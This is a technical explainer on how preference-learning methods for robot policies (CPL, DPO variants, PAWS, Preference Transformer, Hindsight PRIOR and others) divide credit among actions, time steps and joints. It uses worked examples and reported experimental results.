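Clipping reduces noise but adds bias. Once an action's ratio passes the limit, the clipped term no longer changes with that action's probability. The action then gets no more credit from the comparison until the robot collects new data, even if it was the grasp that opened the drawer. One ratio also covers all the numbers in an action, so a large change in one joint can stop the learning for the others. With the small shifts above, about 5% of the arm's actions have ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2, compared with 33% of the humanoid's.

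### Chunks, tokens and generated movements

Many current robots run on *vision-language-action models*, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models often predict a *chunk* of several consecutive actions at once. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a real two-armed robot whose chunks cover 50 steps with 20 numbers each, so a single prediction contains 1,000 numbers.

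Predicting actions in chunks reduces the number of terms in the loss, but not the number of action values that share a label. In one experiment in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, each segment covered 160 steps and the policy predicted 16 actions at a time. The loss had ten terms per segment instead of 160, which saved memory, but each term covered 16 times as many values. Because all the actions in a chunk share one term, the loss has no separate weights for a good grasp and a poor approach just before it in the same chunk.

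Some models represent actions as *tokens*, the discrete units language models use for text. They divide the range of each action number into many narrow intervals and predict a probability for every interval. *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of eight actions with seven numbers each, or 56 tokens. The probability of a chunk is the product of its token probabilities, so a preference loss weights all 56 equally.

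*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that token probabilities are a poor measure of physical error. If a robot's hand should move 20 millimetres to reach a handle, a model that predicts 21 and one that predicts 90 may give the correct token the same low probability, but only the first would still reach the handle. Conversely, training can shift probability from a rejected token to the neighbouring one, which produces almost the same movement.

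Chen and colleagues created their preference pairs without human labels. They drew the future paths of several points onto the camera image, then treated the chunk that had produced those paths as preferred and a chunk from another training example as rejected. They trained OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on these pairs with DPO and then on ordinary demonstrations. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, rose by 3.15%. The second stage also transferred what the model had learned from the pairs, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of DPO alone.

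Flow policies, like diffusion policies, start from random noise and provide no convenient log-probability. A flow policy learns a velocity v that carries the noise z towards an action a, and preference methods score the action by the error in predicting that velocity:

$$\ell(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{u,z}\big[\lVert v(a_u,u,s)-(a-z)\rVert^2\big],\qquad a_u=(1-u)z+ua$$

Here u runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (the finished action). A smaller error counts as a higher probability.

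Training estimates this average from random draws of u and z, so the same comparison gets a different score each time. Using the same draws for the policy and the reference policy cancels part of this variation. But credit must now be divided among the stages of generation as well as over time and joints. If the hand approached the drawer from the wrong side, the label doesn't show which stage caused the error, and the update applies to whichever stage the random draw selected.

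Despite this, preference training has produced large gains on such policies. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation* tested it on GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model that generates actions with a flow policy. The test used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks for a simulated arm, with only five demonstrations and 20 of the model's own attempts per task. A program compared segments by their progress relative to the demonstrations and produced 47,878 labelled pairs. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. Training the model to copy the demonstrations and its successful attempts reached 64.8%, even though it used the simulator's record of which attempts had succeeded.

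Several settings in this experiment limited the noise. Both segments in a pair had to start at about the same stage of the task, and the program discarded pairs with nearly equal progress. The loss clipped each chunk's term at 0.2 and gave the rejected segment a quarter of the preferred segment's weight. No separate test shows how much each setting helped. Preference training failed on one task, putting two coffee pots on a stove. The model succeeded in none of its 20 attempts before this training and in 1.3% of attempts afterward.

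Longer segments can help even though they add noise. In a simulated task where the robot places a square nut on a rod, the success rate was 54% with segments of 100 steps, 71% with 150 and 72% with 200. The researchers think the shorter segments contained too little meaningful movement to compare.

### Preferred actions can lose probability too

A direct loss rewards the gap between the preferred and rejected segments, so it can fall even while the preferred actions become less likely. Suppose two segments pass through the same state, where one number in the preferred action was 0.3 and the same number in the rejected action was 0.1. If the policy outputs m, CPL's squared-distance score gives a gap of

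$$-(m-0.3)^2+(m-0.1)^2=0.4m-0.08$$

This gap keeps growing as m increases. At m = 0.3 the policy reproduces the preferred action exactly, but the loss is lower at m = 1 and lower still at m = 5. Training on this pair alone would push the output past the preferred action until something else stopped it.

Subtracting a reference policy's score doesn't prevent this. The reference policy is frozen, so its score changes the constant −0.08 but not the term 0.4m. CPL's bias regulariser λ does create a stopping point. With λ = 0.5, the best output is 0.5, which still overshoots the preferred action by 0.2. With λ = 0.25, the weight in the GR00T experiment, the best output is 0.37.

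The overshoot also amplifies accidental differences. With λ = 0.5, the best output for a single pair overshoots the preferred action in every dimension by the full difference between the two actions. If the humanoid's elbow happened to be higher in the preferred segment, the policy learns to raise it even higher. Other comparisons can cancel these errors, but a robot with more joints has more errors to cancel.

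Behaviour cloning anchors the output more directly. When applied to the preferred action, its pull towards 0.3 grows as the output moves away, while the push from the preference loss has a fixed maximum, so the output settles at a finite distance from 0.3. Hejna and colleagues tried one version of CPL with a behaviour-cloning term and another with a reference policy, but the bias regulariser worked best in their experiments.

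Wu and colleagues observed the runaway effect on their two-armed robot. They compared several losses on a task of packing cosmetics, after one round of training on human corrections. Their full method adds behaviour cloning and an *absolute anchor* to DPO. For each recorded chunk, let r be a scaled measure of how much the policy's prediction error has fallen below the reference policy's. The anchor adds the penalty

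$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{r})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-r})$$

The penalty is smallest at r = 0 and grows in both directions, so it limits how far the policy moves from the reference on each preferred or rejected chunk. The table shows success rates with the objects starting in familiar places and in places the original training never covered.

| Training loss | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
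| DPO and behaviour cloning | 87% | 70% |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and absolute anchor | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

Under DPO alone, r for the preferred actions fell to around −100, while the gap between preferred and rejected actions stayed positive throughout training. The robot had almost stopped working, even though training was going well by the measure that DPO optimizes. This version of DPO included a reference policy, which confirms that including a reference in the gap is not enough to prevent this.

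Behaviour cloning prevented the collapse, but adding DPO to it gave slightly worse results than behaviour cloning alone. The cloning term stabilised the preferred actions, while r for the rejected actions kept falling without limit. Wu and colleagues think this distorted the movements the policy generated. Comparing against rejected actions helped only once the absolute anchor limited r for both preferred and rejected actions, and it then helped most in the new places. These results come from one task on one robot, but the fall from about 90% to 13% is far too large to be due to chance.

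Wu and colleagues separately compared their method, which contrasts chunks state by state, with one that contrasts whole trajectories. Over four tasks and two base models, their method succeeded 3 to 7 percentage points more often. They attribute the difference mainly to the long sum over a trajectory, which dilutes the signal for each state. Part of the gap may instead come from the absolute anchor, which the standard trajectory-level loss lacks.

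### Hands and humanoids

None of the experiments in this section varies the number of joints on the same task, so they don't test the kd calculation directly. Wu and colleagues leave dexterous manipulation to future work. GR00T's developers built it for humanoids, but the LIBERO-10 test used a single arm. Assmus and colleagues left out simulated robots whose attempts often end early, which would exclude a humanoid that often falls. *NeurRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning arm movements, mentions a project in which Yuan and colleagues used preferences to tune a diffusion controller for a four-legged robot.

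The closest evidence comes from the simulated pen-turning hand, on which DPPO clearly beat the two-stage methods. Equal credit can therefore work when each action has six times as many numbers as an action of the Meta-World arm, at least when a preference predictor supplies many extra labels.

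## Is it better to update on whole segments or on single actions?

Taranovic and colleagues designed their method, PAWS, to give every action in a segment the same weight. They argue that a model that learned from whole segments gives unreliable scores for single steps, so estimating how good each action was and imitating only the good ones often fails as a way to stop reinforcing irrelevant movements.

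PAWS first trains a network to estimate advantages from the comparisons, then trains the policy using that network's output, so it is not strictly a direct method. But the second stage is a form of imitation, which means PAWS needs no value function and no reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

### Why totals are more reliable than their parts

In the opening drawer example, two learners divided a total score of 3 differently among the approach, grasp, pull and hold. If the first learner's scores of −3, +2, +4 and 0 are right, the second learner's scores of +3, 0, 0 and 0 are off by +6, −2, −4 and 0. These errors cancel in the total, so training never corrects them. Updating the policy on the second learner's step scores will strongly reinforce the collision with the cabinet. Updating it on the total uses a correct number but credits the collision as much as the grasp.

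Taranovic and colleagues describe the problem as a *distribution shift*, because the model learns from segments but the algorithm then uses it to score single steps. This description fits the Transformer they tested better than their simpler network. The Transformer uses the whole segment to score each step, so a step on its own is an unfamiliar input. The simpler network scores each step separately and adds up the scores, so its inputs are of the same kind in training and in use. Its step scores are unreliable because the segment labels don't determine them. Updating on whole segments doesn't remove that ambiguity, but it avoids relying on a particular division of credit among the steps.

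### How PAWS weights the segments

The first stage fits step advantages A_φ(s, a) with the Bradley-Terry formula, using their sum over a segment, A_φ(σ), as the score. The second stage decides how much to imitate each segment. It looks for a distribution p over segments that has a high average advantage but stays close to the distribution p_D of the recordings:

$$\max_p\ \sum_\sigma p(\sigma)A_\phi(\sigma)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_D)\le\epsilon$$

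KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. Let λ be the Lagrange multiplier for this limit (it is unrelated to CPL's λ). Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p^*(\sigma)\propto p_D(\sigma)\,e^{A_\phi(\sigma)/\lambda}$$

The policy then imitates the recorded segments with these exponential weights, by maximizing

$$\sum_\sigma e^{A_\phi(\sigma)/\lambda}\sum_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

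Inverse preference learning (IPL) and PAWS use weights of the same form, but IPL computes one for each action, while PAWS applies one weight to all 64 actions in a segment. These weights are always positive, so PAWS may give a bad segment almost no weight but never pushes the policy away from it. This prevents the runaway effect seen with DPO, in which the policy overshoots the preferred actions.

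A small λ concentrates the weight on a few segments, and a large λ makes PAWS copy good and bad segments almost equally. Instead of setting λ by hand, the user chooses an *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where w_i is the weight of segment i. This is the number of equally weighted segments that would be about as informative as the weighted set. The algorithm searches for the λ that produces the chosen value.

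The table shows how this works for four drawer segments with made-up advantages.

| Segment | Total advantage | Share of weight, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neat approach, drawer opens | 2 | 87% | 64% | 35% |
| Clumsy approach, drawer opens | 1 | 12% | 24% | 27% |
| Neat approach, gripper misses | 0 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Clumsy approach, gripper misses | −1 | 0.2% | 3% | 17% |
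| Effective sample size | | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

With λ = 1, the two segments with a neat approach have 73% of the weight, so the policy learns to approach neatly. Equal weights within segments work here because each approach occurs with each outcome. But if the dataset contains only the second and third segments, as in the opening example, the clumsy approach has 73% of the weight and the policy learns to swing wide.

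### How well PAWS performed

Taranovic and colleagues tested on ten Meta-World tasks, using 64-step segments and ten training runs per task. They set the effective sample size to 10% of the data, equivalent to about 100 of the 1,000 segments in 500 comparisons. They also tested a version that uses the same advantage networks but gives each action its own weight. The table shows average success rates in percent.

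| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| CPL | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS, Transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| PAWS, simpler network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| Single-step weights, Transformer | 44 | 63 |
| Single-step weights, simpler network | 40 | 67 |

With 500 comparisons, switching PAWS from single-step weights to segment weights raised success by 11 to 15 percentage points, which is good evidence that these networks' scores for single steps were unreliable. But P-IQL and Preference Transformer, a two-stage method whose reward network reads whole segments, also train the policy with scores for single steps. Both did better than the single-step version of PAWS, possibly because they learn value functions that pass credit between steps. PAWS with segment weights beat the better of the two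 by only about five points, so other methods would probably gain less than 11 to 15 points from switching to segment weights.

With 500 comparisons, PAWS came first or tied for first on eight of the ten tasks. CPL was slightly ahead on the other two, pressing a button and opening a drawer. With 50 comparisons, PAWS led Preference Transformer by only 1.5 points. PAWS also did worse than plain imitation on three tasks, including opening the drawer, where its two versions reached 44% and 40% and imitation reached 54%.

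The 10% setting may explain some of this weakness, because it leaves the equivalent of only ten segments when there are 50 comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues tried six settings from 5% to 50% on three tasks, including the drawer task. With 500 comparisons, 10% worked best, but with 50, a larger share did better. They used 10% for all the Meta-World results in the table, so PAWS might do better with small datasets if the user adjusted the percentage.

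On four simulated walking and running robots, the better version of PAWS beat every other method with both 50 and 500 comparisons. The largest gain was on the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, where PAWS earned an average reward of 1,483 with 500 comparisons and the next best method earned 1,118. The version with the simpler network was less dependable, and with 50 comparisons on the same robot it earned 810, less than the 1,019 from plain imitation.

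PAWS also did well with the labels from ten people. On the door task, its two versions succeeded 86% and 82% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On the button task, they reached 56% and 57%, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer. Only their lead over plain imitation was statistically reliable on that task.

These results from human labels are hard to compare with those from program-generated labels because the recorded segments probably differed too. Plain imitation doesn't depend on the labels, yet its success rate on the door task was 48% in the main experiment and 74% in the one with human labels, while on the button task it fell from 69% to 45%.

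### Shorter updates and shorter queries

Taranovic and colleagues trained the Transformer once on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then updated the policy with shorter and shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8, which is close to the 63% they got with single-step weights.

This is consistent with the case for asking people about shorter segments. The experiment shortened only the pieces used for the update, so the network had to score stretches much shorter than any it had learned from. If people compare 8-step segments, the network learns from 8-step totals and can score 8-step pieces more reliably. SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, keeps the two lengths equal because it updates the policy on the same segments the viewers compared.

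In a second experiment, Taranovic and colleagues changed both lengths together. They sampled 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments, 20,000 of 32-step segments and so on, to keep the number of steps used to train the network about the same. PAWS performed about equally well at all lengths. Single-step weights matched PAWS when the segments were one step long, because the two methods are then identical, but got much worse as segments grew to about 16 steps and stayed poor beyond that.

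Both experiments suggest that the update should use segments about as long as those in the comparisons. Neither shows which length people should judge, because a program supplied the labels. In the second experiment, short segments also had many more labels than long ones. At the same rate, single steps would require 640,000 comparisons.

### When one weight per segment is enough

Equal weights do no harm if the quality of the robot's actions is steady within each segment. When the quality varies, we can use the earlier model of independent, normally distributed advantages to calculate how much harm equal weights do. Suppose each 64-step segment consists of equally long stretches of steady quality, and the network predicts every segment's total perfectly.

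If the totals have standard deviation s, the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−s²/λ²) of the data, so a target of 10% gives λ = s/1.52. The table shows the average weight of an action whose advantage is one standard deviation above the mean, relative to that of an average action.

| Steps of steady quality | Relative weight of a good action |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 |

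Perfect step scores would give a relative weight of 4.6 in every row. Segment weights match that when quality is steady throughout a segment, but they barely favour good actions when quality changes at every step. They still favour good actions on average because, in this model, the other stretches are no better or worse when the action is good. If bad approaches usually come before good grasps, segment weights can favour the bad approaches, as in the opening example.

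Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect single-step weights to do better when random noise affects each action separately, though they didn't test it.

### How the flawed behaviour was made

Whether equal weights work therefore depends on how researchers produce the bad behaviour in their datasets. For each task, the PAWS recordings came from four versions of one policy, which Taranovic and colleagues saved at different points in its training. On the door task, these versions succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time. A segment from the worst version is likely to be poor throughout, so a method can do well by recognising which version produced a segment and copying the best one.

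The labels add to this effect because the program labeled as preferred the segment whose actions had the higher total log-probability under the best version. A segment that this version produced tends to score well, while an equally good way of opening the door may score badly. But the rule isn't obviously biased against CPL, which also scores a segment by adding up log-probabilities.

Taranovic and colleagues argue that policies of different skill resemble human operators more closely than random noise does. They describe the flawed data used for CPL as expert actions with added noise, but Hejna and colleagues added the noise to the actions of half-trained policies, which presumably made systematic mistakes as well. The Meta-World data in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) is closer to that description, since most of the recordings come from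 scripted experts with random noise of three different strengths. The rest come from experts prepared for a different starting position or a different task, so even this dataset contains some errors that persist throughout an attempt.

Results from another group show how much the recordings matter. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) first ran CPL on the original recordings and came close to the published results on most tasks. They then made their own recordings of the same six tasks, one set from policies that succeeded about 50% of the time and another that also included policies that succeeded 20% of the time. The table gives average success in percent with one comparison per segment, and its first row shows the figures Hejna and colleagues published.

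| Recordings | Copying preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | 63 | 68 |
| New, one skill level | 55 | 69 | 51 |
| New, two skill levels | 44 | 58 | 40 |

CPL went from first place to last, even though Cho and colleagues left its settings unchanged. They had made two other changes to the data: they kept the steps after the robot succeeded, which the original code removed, and they didn't retrain the labelling expert on the recordings, which may have made the labels noisier. The experiment can't show which change hurt CPL most, but it shows that a ranking of methods on one dataset may not hold on another, even for the same tasks.

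Real operators seem to make both kinds of mistake. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) collected demonstrations of simulated kitchen and assembly tasks from five people with no technical or gaming background. The participants were not told to make mistakes, but many demonstrations contained serious errors, and robots trained on these demonstrations often failed on every attempt. Some of the demonstrations also contained parts worth copying.

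GiB gives each subtask in a demonstration a weight of 0 or 1. It first identifies demonstrations that agree with the majority, then measures how far each subtask in every demonstration departs from the usual pattern, and discards the most unusual subtasks. Sojib and colleagues report that this produced better policies than using all the data or filtering it in other ways. But the method assumes that most demonstrations are good, and it may discard a skilful but unusual solution.

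Subtasks could also be a useful unit for preference learning. Quality is more likely to be steady within each segment if people compare complete approaches and complete grasps than if a program cuts recordings every 64 steps. Quality can still change suddenly within a subtask, though. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses recordings in which a person can take over from the robot at any moment, and weights each short chunk of actions separately.

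### Measuring whether the credit is right

Success rates are a poor test of credit assignment, since a robot may open the drawer despite having learned a clumsy approach. Taranovic and colleagues also measured credit more directly. For 1,000 segments per task, they ranked the actions by their probability under the expert policy and again under the learned policy. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

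The average correlation was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights. If the log-probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the learned policy ordered about 57% of action pairs the same way as the expert with segment weights and 52% with single-step weights, compared with 50% by chance. Segment weights gave better agreement on nine of the ten tasks, but the policy still failed to recover most of the expert's ordering.

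Equal weights produced the better ranking of actions within segments, probably because good actions appeared in many highly weighted segments. The policy would then have learned to make them more probable than the bad ones.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, argues that models trained on preferences already contain information about how much credit each token should get. The correlations suggest that robot policies also contain some information of this kind, but not much.

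This measure gives a low score to a learned policy that finds a different good solution, because the expert policy also supplied the labels. The correlation is also a poor predictor of success on a given task. In the task of sweeping an object into a hole, segment weights gave a correlation of 0.00 but a success rate of 74%. On the lever task, the correlation was −0.26, yet PAWS had the highest success rate of any method.

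A cleaner test would plant a mistake whose position is known. A researcher could force a good policy to make one bad movement at a random step, then let it continue. A program or a person would then compare the resulting segments with others. If a method scores each step, the researcher can check how often the planted action gets the lowest score in its segment. In a 64-step segment, random guessing would find it 1 time in 64. If a method doesn't score steps, the researcher can check whether training makes the planted action less probable than the good actions around it.

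This test would show the drawback of weighting every action in a segment equally. If the planted mistake lowered a segment's total by one standard deviation, then with the 10% setting and the normal model above, PAWS would reduce the weight of all 64 actions by 78%, including the 63 that were fine. It would avoid copying the mistake but lose most of the good data around it.

The researcher could also vary how long the mistake lasts, from a single step to the whole segment. Single-step weights should have the greatest advantage when the mistake is shortest, provided the step scores are accurate enough, and segment weights should do best when it is longest. Running both methods on the same recordings would show how long a mistake has to last before segment weights work better.

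## Can credit be worked out after the comparison?

Researchers can also add information to a recorded segment after the viewer has compared it with another, which is called *hindsight relabeling*. Many ways of dividing credit fit the same label, so choosing between them requires information beyond that label. The five methods below get this information from patterns across many labels, a model of how the robot moves, an expert demonstration, the steps that followed each action, or the policy that acted. The first four train a reward model, while the last, policy-labeled preference learning, is a direct method.

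### What step weights would do in a direct loss

The simplest addition is a weight w_t for each step, which estimates how much that step influenced the viewer. The researchers who proposed such weights used them to train reward models, but a direct loss could use them too. It would multiply each log-probability by its weight:

$$S_w(\sigma)=\alpha k\sum_t w_t\log\pi(a_t|s_t),\qquad \sum_t w_t=1$$

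The factor k keeps the average multiplier at 1, so equal weights of 1/k reproduce the unweighted CPL loss. In the gradient, the shared weight α(1 − P) becomes α(1 − P)·k·w_t for the action at step t.

In the three-step drawer example, suppose the weights in both segments are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The multipliers are then 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4. The policy starts with P = 0.45, so the pull has a weight of 1.32 in the update, while the swing and the grasp have 0.17 each. The table compares the result of one training step of size 1 with the earlier result for equal weights.

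| Action | Segment | Before | After, equal weights | After, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing wide | preferred | 20% | 41% | 25% |
| Grasp the handle | preferred | 50% | 66% | 54% |
| Pull | preferred | 50% | 66% | 79% |
| Move straight to the handle | rejected | 50% | 27% | 44% |
| Close the gripper too early | rejected | 40% | 23% | 35% |
| Pull back empty | rejected | 50% | 34% | 21% |

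The weights prevent most of the damage to the neat approach, but they also slow learning about the grasp, which decided whether the pull would work. Wrong weights can do much more harm than equal ones. If the weights were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, perhaps because the wide swing looked striking, the same training step would raise the probability of the swing from 20% to 83%.

Weights also change the policy that unlimited training would produce. In the earlier example, 80% of viewers preferred a final grasp to closing on air, so CPL made the grasp four times as probable. With a multiplier of 2.4 on the last step, the loss is lowest when the grasp is only 1.8 times as probable, because 1.8 to the power 2.4 is about 4. This is correct if viewers give that step 2.4 times the usual weight, since the 80% then exaggerates the grasp's advantage. Otherwise, the policy learns too weak a preference at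 the step the weights emphasise.

Weighting the steps changes which divisions of credit fit the label, but many still fit, because a weighted comparison adds only one row to the matrix of comparisons. For example, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on a two-step segment, the policy can raise the first action's log-probability by 4 units and lower the second's by 1 without changing the loss.

### Learning the weights from the labels

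Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, train a reward model that learns the step weights from the comparisons themselves. It scores a segment as

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward r̂_t depends on everything the robot has done in the segment up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. The weights come from an attention layer, the part of a transformer network that decides how much each step should draw on every other step:

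$$w_t=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{q_i\cdot h_j}}$$

Here q and h are lists of numbers that the network computes for each step. The fraction is the share of step i's attention that goes to step t, and w_t is the average of these shares.

Kim and colleagues had two reasons for this design. Psychological research suggests that remarkable moments dominate people's judgements, and someone watching a video sees each moment in light of earlier ones. But the model receives only the segments and their labels, and the labels constrain only the products w_t·r̂_t. For example, a step with weight 0.8 and reward 1 contributes as much as a step with weight 0.1 and reward 8.

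Kim and colleagues drop the importance weights after training the reward model and use only r̂_t for reinforcement learning. The second of those steps would therefore receive eight times the reward of the first, although both contributed equally to the predicted preference. Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

They tested the method on pairs of 100-step segments, labelling the comparisons themselves. The tasks were guiding a four-legged robot through a maze, making simulated robots hop and walk, and using a robot arm to lift a cube or put a can in a bin. The table shows average scores, which for the arm are success rates in percent. Both baselines add up rewards with equal weights. One scores each step separately, and the other uses an LSTM, an older kind of network that also uses earlier steps.

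| Tasks | True reward | Separate steps | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain was large in the maze but only two points on the arm tasks. Kim and colleagues didn't test the same transformer with equal weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contributed. Some evidence suggests that the transformer's use of history matters more than the weights. When a program labelled the maze segments by adding up true rewards, every step counted equally, so no step deserved extra weight. Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, against 26.3 for the model that scores steps separately and 39.0 for the LSTM.

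The evidence that the weights mark important moments consists of plots of two maze segments and some videos. In the plots, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These are sensible moments to emphasise, but a few examples can't show how often the weights are wrong.

### Taking the weights from a world model

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take the weights from a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its earlier states and actions. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, assumes that viewers attend to the steps most useful for predicting what comes next. A surprising step isn't necessarily useful in this sense. If the handle slips out of the gripper for no visible reason, the slip is hard to predict, but the steps before it may get little attention from the model.

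The world model is also a transformer, and the importance a_t of step t is its share of the attention, averaged over the network's layers. The method adds up the reward model's current predictions for the segment and redistributes the total in proportion to importance. The results serve as targets in an extra term of the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_t\big(\hat r_t-a_t\hat G\big)^2,\qquad \hat G=\sum_t\hat r_t$$

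L_pref is the usual preference loss, and λ sets the strength of the extra term. If the predicted total is 3 and the importances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the targets are 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4.

Since importances are never negative, all the targets in a segment have the same sign as its total. In the opening example of the drawer, the correct scores for the approach, grasp, pull and hold were −3, +2, +4 and 0, which add up to 3. Hindsight PRIOR could give the collision with the cabinet a target near zero, but never a negative one. If the world model attended closely to the collision, the target would be large and positive. The preference loss on other comparisons would then have to correct it.

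Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six Meta-World tasks and three simulated locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC). The robot kept practising during training, and a program compared its segments by total true reward. Each method's score was its performance relative to a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training, so faster learning also raised the score. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on Meta-World and 0.59 on DMC. The paper reports gains of 20% and 15%, which match the method's lead over the average of its four competitors. Its lead over the best competitor was 18% on Meta-World and 7% on DMC.

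Unlike Kim and colleagues, Verma and Metcalf tested whether the weights helped. When they spread the predicted total evenly over the steps, their method did about as well as PEBBLE, the two-stage method it was built on, and sometimes slightly better. Attention-based importances did better than an even split. A version meant to exaggerate the differences between steps performed about the same as the original. In that version, the largest importance could be at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest, so a mild preference for some steps seems to be enough. When Verma and Metcalf made λ so large that the importances outweighed the labels, the robot learned nothing useful; importance alone does not indicate whether a step was good or bad.

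The link between prediction and human attention is weak in theory. In a simulated arm task, the current state and action largely determine the next state, so a perfect world model would hardly need earlier steps. But Verma and Metcalf found that their model attended to earlier steps. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, it attended to the point where the character began a jump. That point seems a reasonable summary of the jump, but the physics didn't require the model to attend to it, and a model trained differently might attend to other steps. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that people may disagree about which states are important, and they leave a comparison with human attention to future work.

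### Taking the weights from a demonstration

A demonstration provides more direct information about the task. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weight each step by its similarity to an expert's behaviour. For every recorded state and action, they find the distance d_t to the nearest state and action in the demonstration and compute

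$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

A small τ concentrates the weight on the steps closest to the demonstration, and a very large τ makes the weights nearly equal. With τ = 0.7, which worked best in the tests, a step about 1.5 units closer to the demonstration than another gets eight times its weight. The reward model then scores a segment by Σ w_t·r̂(s_t, a_t), and a standard offline algorithm trains the policy on the rewards.

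The experiments used one demonstration and 100 or 200 comparisons on each of eight Meta-World tasks. With 200 comparisons, the weighted reward model averaged 69%, compared with 42% for the same model without weights, 39% for Preference Transformer and 29% for inverse preference learning. The difference between the weighted and unweighted models was largest on a sweeping task, where the weighted model reached 75% and the unweighted one 23%. On a task where the arm puts a lid on a box, the weighted model reached 41% and the unweighted one 2%. The drawer task left little room for improvement, with the unweighted model at 95% and the weighted one at 100%.

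The demonstration gave the method information that those competitors lacked, but methods that used the same demonstration in other ways also did worse. The average was 41% when Gao, Shi and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the demonstration before learning from comparisons, and 45% when they used the demonstration to generate extra comparisons.

They also tested their weights in the extra loss term from Hindsight PRIOR. The table gives success rates in percent with 200 comparisons.

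| How the weights enter | Sweep | Handle pull | Dial turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| As targets in an extra loss | 37 | 33 | 38 |
| As multipliers on the rewards | 75 | 59 | 48 |

The same weights were far more useful as multipliers. Gao, Shi and colleagues think the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. So how a method uses its weights matters a great deal, and weights that work well in a reward model might not work as well in a direct loss.

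This method tends to give mistakes too little weight. A mistake is usually far from anything in the demonstration, so it gets little weight even in the rejected segment, where it may be the reason for the rejection. In the three-step drawer example, suppose the demonstration shows a neat approach, a grasp and a pull. In the preferred segment, the swing might then get a weight of 0.1, and the grasp and the successful pull 0.45 each. In the rejected segment, the neat approach might get 0.8, and the two failed steps 0.1 each. If a direct loss used these weights, one training step would lower the probability of the neat approach from 50% to 20%, compared with 27% under equal weights.

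Other comparisons would counteract this if neat approaches appeared more often in preferred segments. The value function that follows the reward model can also pass credit back from later success, but a direct loss has no such function. The method can also undervalue a good solution that looks different from the single demonstration. With ordinary distance on Meta-World, the calculation uses 39 state numbers and only four action numbers, so the weight may depend mostly on where the arm and drawer are and very little on the robot's actions.

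### Did the heavily weighted steps matter to the viewer?

The three weighting methods assume that the steps they emphasise influenced the viewer's choice. Most of the experiments can't test this because a program supplied the labels. In the Hindsight PRIOR experiments, the program added up the true rewards of all steps with equal weights, so a faithful model of this "viewer" would use equal weights too. The unequal weights still helped, but that isn't evidence about human attention. They probably steered the reward model towards a more useful reward function among the many that fitted the labels.

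Program-generated labels are also a poor guide to human ones. Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with a program's and found frequent disagreement on every task they checked. In one pair, the program picked the segment in which a four-legged robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over. A person would consider the flip decisive, but the program's reward formula didn't account for it.

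Gao, Shi and colleagues also collected 200 human comparisons for each of two tasks. Their method reached 56% on the box task and 70% on sweeping an object into a hole, while Preference Transformer reached 19% and 39%. They suggest that a few key states determine human preferences and that their weights identify those states. But they didn't report results for an unweighted version with the human labels, and the demonstration could have helped simply by showing what success looks like.

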